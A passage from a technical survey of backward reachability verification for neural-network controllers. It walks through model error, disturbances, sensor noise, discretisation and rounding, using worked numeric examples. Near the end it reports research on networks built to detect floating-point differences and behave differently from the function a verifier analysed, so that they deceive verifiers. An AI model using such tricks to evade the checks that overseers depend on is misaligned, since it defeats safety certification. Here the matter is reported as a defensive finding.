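| Quantised states | linear for each command | any with finitely many commands | union of polytopes | exact for the rounded loop | ACAS Xu (8) |
| Method of Everett and colleagues | linear | any that CROWN can bound | union of polytopes | inner | double integrator (2) |
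| BURNS | nonlinear | ReLU | union of balls | inner | TORA (4) |
| SHARP, CRISP, CLEAN | nonlinear | ReLU | box | inner | Attitude (6) |
| BernBRS | linearised | Bernstein polynomials | union of regions | inner and outer | HalfCheetah (17) |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because the sets differ greatly in tightness, number of steps and region covered. BernBRS, for example, handled 17 variables only within boxes around a few recorded falls.

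### The plant model and its disturbances

Every certificate applies to a mathematical model. Rober and colleagues assume that the matrices A and B and the vector c are known. If these values are wrong, even an exact backward set for the model can omit states that lead to a collision.

In the one-dimensional example with an obstacle at [2.1, 2.3], only states in [1.1, 1.3] enter the obstacle at the next step under the model, so 1.4 looks safe. But if the motor delivers only 80% of each commanded control, the network's output of 1 at x = 1.4 moves the system to 2.2, inside the obstacle.

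The usual remedy is to treat the model error as a disturbance. Here the error is at most 0.2, and allowing any disturbance up to that size enlarges the dangerous set to [0.95, 1.5], which includes 1.4. DRiPy can do this for nonlinear plants. The resulting set is larger because the disturbance can take its worst value at every state, even where the model is accurate.

Akinwande and colleagues define the disturbance as a rate, which the model multiplies by the length of the time step. An engineer who expects errors of 0.02 per step, with steps of 0.1 seconds, must therefore allow a disturbance of 0.2. The paper's benchmarks barely test this feature. Attitude has no disturbance, and Unicycle allows 0.0001 on the car's acceleration, which changes its speed by at most 0.00002 per step.

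The guarantee also assumes a known limit on the disturbance. A gust stronger than that limit voids the guarantee, and a normally distributed disturbance has no limit. The analyst can instead choose a limit that the disturbance rarely exceeds. If the probability of exceeding it is at most 0.1% at each step, the probability of exceeding it at any point in 50 steps is at most 5%. A proof under that limit then shows that the loop is safe over those steps with a probability of at least 95%. Conformal prediction, which Xu and colleagues used, requires no limit on the disturbance but gives a weaker guarantee.

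### What the network sees

The analysis usually assumes that the network receives the exact state. In a real system, the network receives a sensor measurement, which has errors.

Suppose the obstacle in the one-dimensional example is [1.5, 1.6]. With perfect measurement, the states that lead to it are [0.75, 0.8]. From 0.72, the system should move to 1.44, short of the obstacle. If the sensor reads 0.1 too high, the network outputs 0.82 instead of 0.72, and the system moves to 1.54, inside the obstacle. Allowing for sensor errors of up to 0.1 in either direction widens the dangerous set to [0.7, 0.85], three times its original width. A network that responds more steeply to its input would amplify the error.

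Everett and colleagues include bounded measurement noise in their forward analysis of linear plants, but assume perfect measurement in the backward part. Their approach should carry over to BReach-LP with two changes. First, CROWN has to bound the network over R_box enlarged by the largest sensor error, so that the region contains every possible measurement. Second, the LPs need the sensor error ν as an extra unknown, and the control constraint becomes

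Φ(x + ν) + β ≤ u ≤ Ψ(x + ν) + α.

The problem is still an LP because the constraints are linear in x, ν and u. For the original target [−1, 1] and errors up to 0.1, the outer approximation grows from [−0.857, 0.857] to [−0.934, 0.934].

If the network receives only a fixed linear combination of the state variables, such as position without speed, the analyst can add that combination to the network as a first layer. This is not enough if the controller estimates speed from earlier positions, because it then has memory. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* covers such controllers, whereas most earlier work on them in feedback loops studied stability.

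### Paths that leave the operating region

Suppose a path starts in the operating region X, leaves it at the first step and enters the obstacle at the second. The state just before the collision is outside X, so P₁ omits it. The analysis can then leave the starting state out of P₂, which makes the path look safe.

For nonlinear plants, Rober and colleagues treat X as a physical limit, such as a top speed, and clip the model's state to keep it within X. This works only if the real vehicle obeys the same limit. They do not clip the state of linear plants, because clipping would make the plants nonlinear.

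The analyst can also use forward analysis to check that the loop stays in X, which is often easier than proving safety. Forward boxes that overlap the obstacle cannot prove that the loop avoids it, but the backward proof still applies if they lie entirely inside X. If the boxes extend outside X, the analyst can enlarge X, but DRiPy then starts from a larger region and may need more passes.

The limits of the operating region X also have to match the rest of the problem. In the Unicycle benchmark, the unsafe region includes speeds of up to 2 in either direction, but X only includes speeds of up to 1. The backward sets therefore omit collisions at speeds above 1.

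### Collisions between two time steps

All the methods in the table check the state only at discrete times, so they can miss a collision between steps. The linear ground robot of Rober and colleagues moves by up to one unit in each coordinate per step, and both coordinates of the obstacle run from −1 to 1. A move from (−1.4, 0.2) to (−0.4, 1.2) starts and ends outside the obstacle, but halfway through, the robot is inside it at (−0.9, 0.7).

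Enlarging the obstacle prevents this. If the robot moves in a straight line at constant speed during each step, it is always within half a unit, in each coordinate, of its position at the nearest time step. Extending the obstacle by half a unit on every side therefore ensures that a robot that avoids the larger square at every time step also avoids the real obstacle between steps. A shorter time step allows a smaller margin but requires more steps to cover the same period.

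The model can also be wrong at the time steps themselves. Akinwande and colleagues compute the next state with Euler's method, which assumes that the rates of change stay constant during a step. For a car in the Unicycle benchmark with a speed of 1.5 and a turn rate of 1 radian per second, the position error is about 0.03 units per 0.2-second step. The obstacle is 0.4 units wide, and the benchmark allows no disturbance in the position to cover this error. The double integrator does not have this problem, because its equations are exact if the control stays constant during each step.

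Forward tools such as CORA and POLAR can enclose the continuous motion between control updates. For backward analysis, continuous-time algorithms exist for linear systems without a neural network, and Hamilton–Jacobi methods exist for nonlinear ones. To use the backward methods in the table on a continuous system, an analyst has to bound the discretisation error and the movement between steps separately.

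### Rounding in the solver and the controller

The proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic, but rounding affects both the program that computes the sets and the network that runs on the vehicle.

The first problem is easier to handle. The safety margin in OVERT's bounds and the solver's proved limits both guard against it. A result far from the safety threshold also helps. The hybrid zonotope test requires a minimum above 1 for safety, so a small numerical error could overturn a result of 1.0000001 but not the earlier result of 1.57.

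The second problem is that the network on the vehicle does not compute exactly the function analyzed in the proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes between bounding a network's exact output and bounding the output that the deployed network computes. The deployed network's output can depend on the order of operations. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 because the computer rounds away the 1, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

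Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in response. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. A certificate for a network from an untrusted source may therefore not hold on the hardware that runs it. The result does not show that ordinary controllers often fail in this way, because these networks were designed to deceive verifiers.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this gap for robustness certificates, which concern a network on its own. In a feedback loop, an engineer who can bound the rounding error in the network's output could add it to the control as another disturbance, so that the backward set also covers the deployed controller. Finding such a bound may be difficult, since Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees for the deployed network take significantly more computation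 than those for the ideal one.
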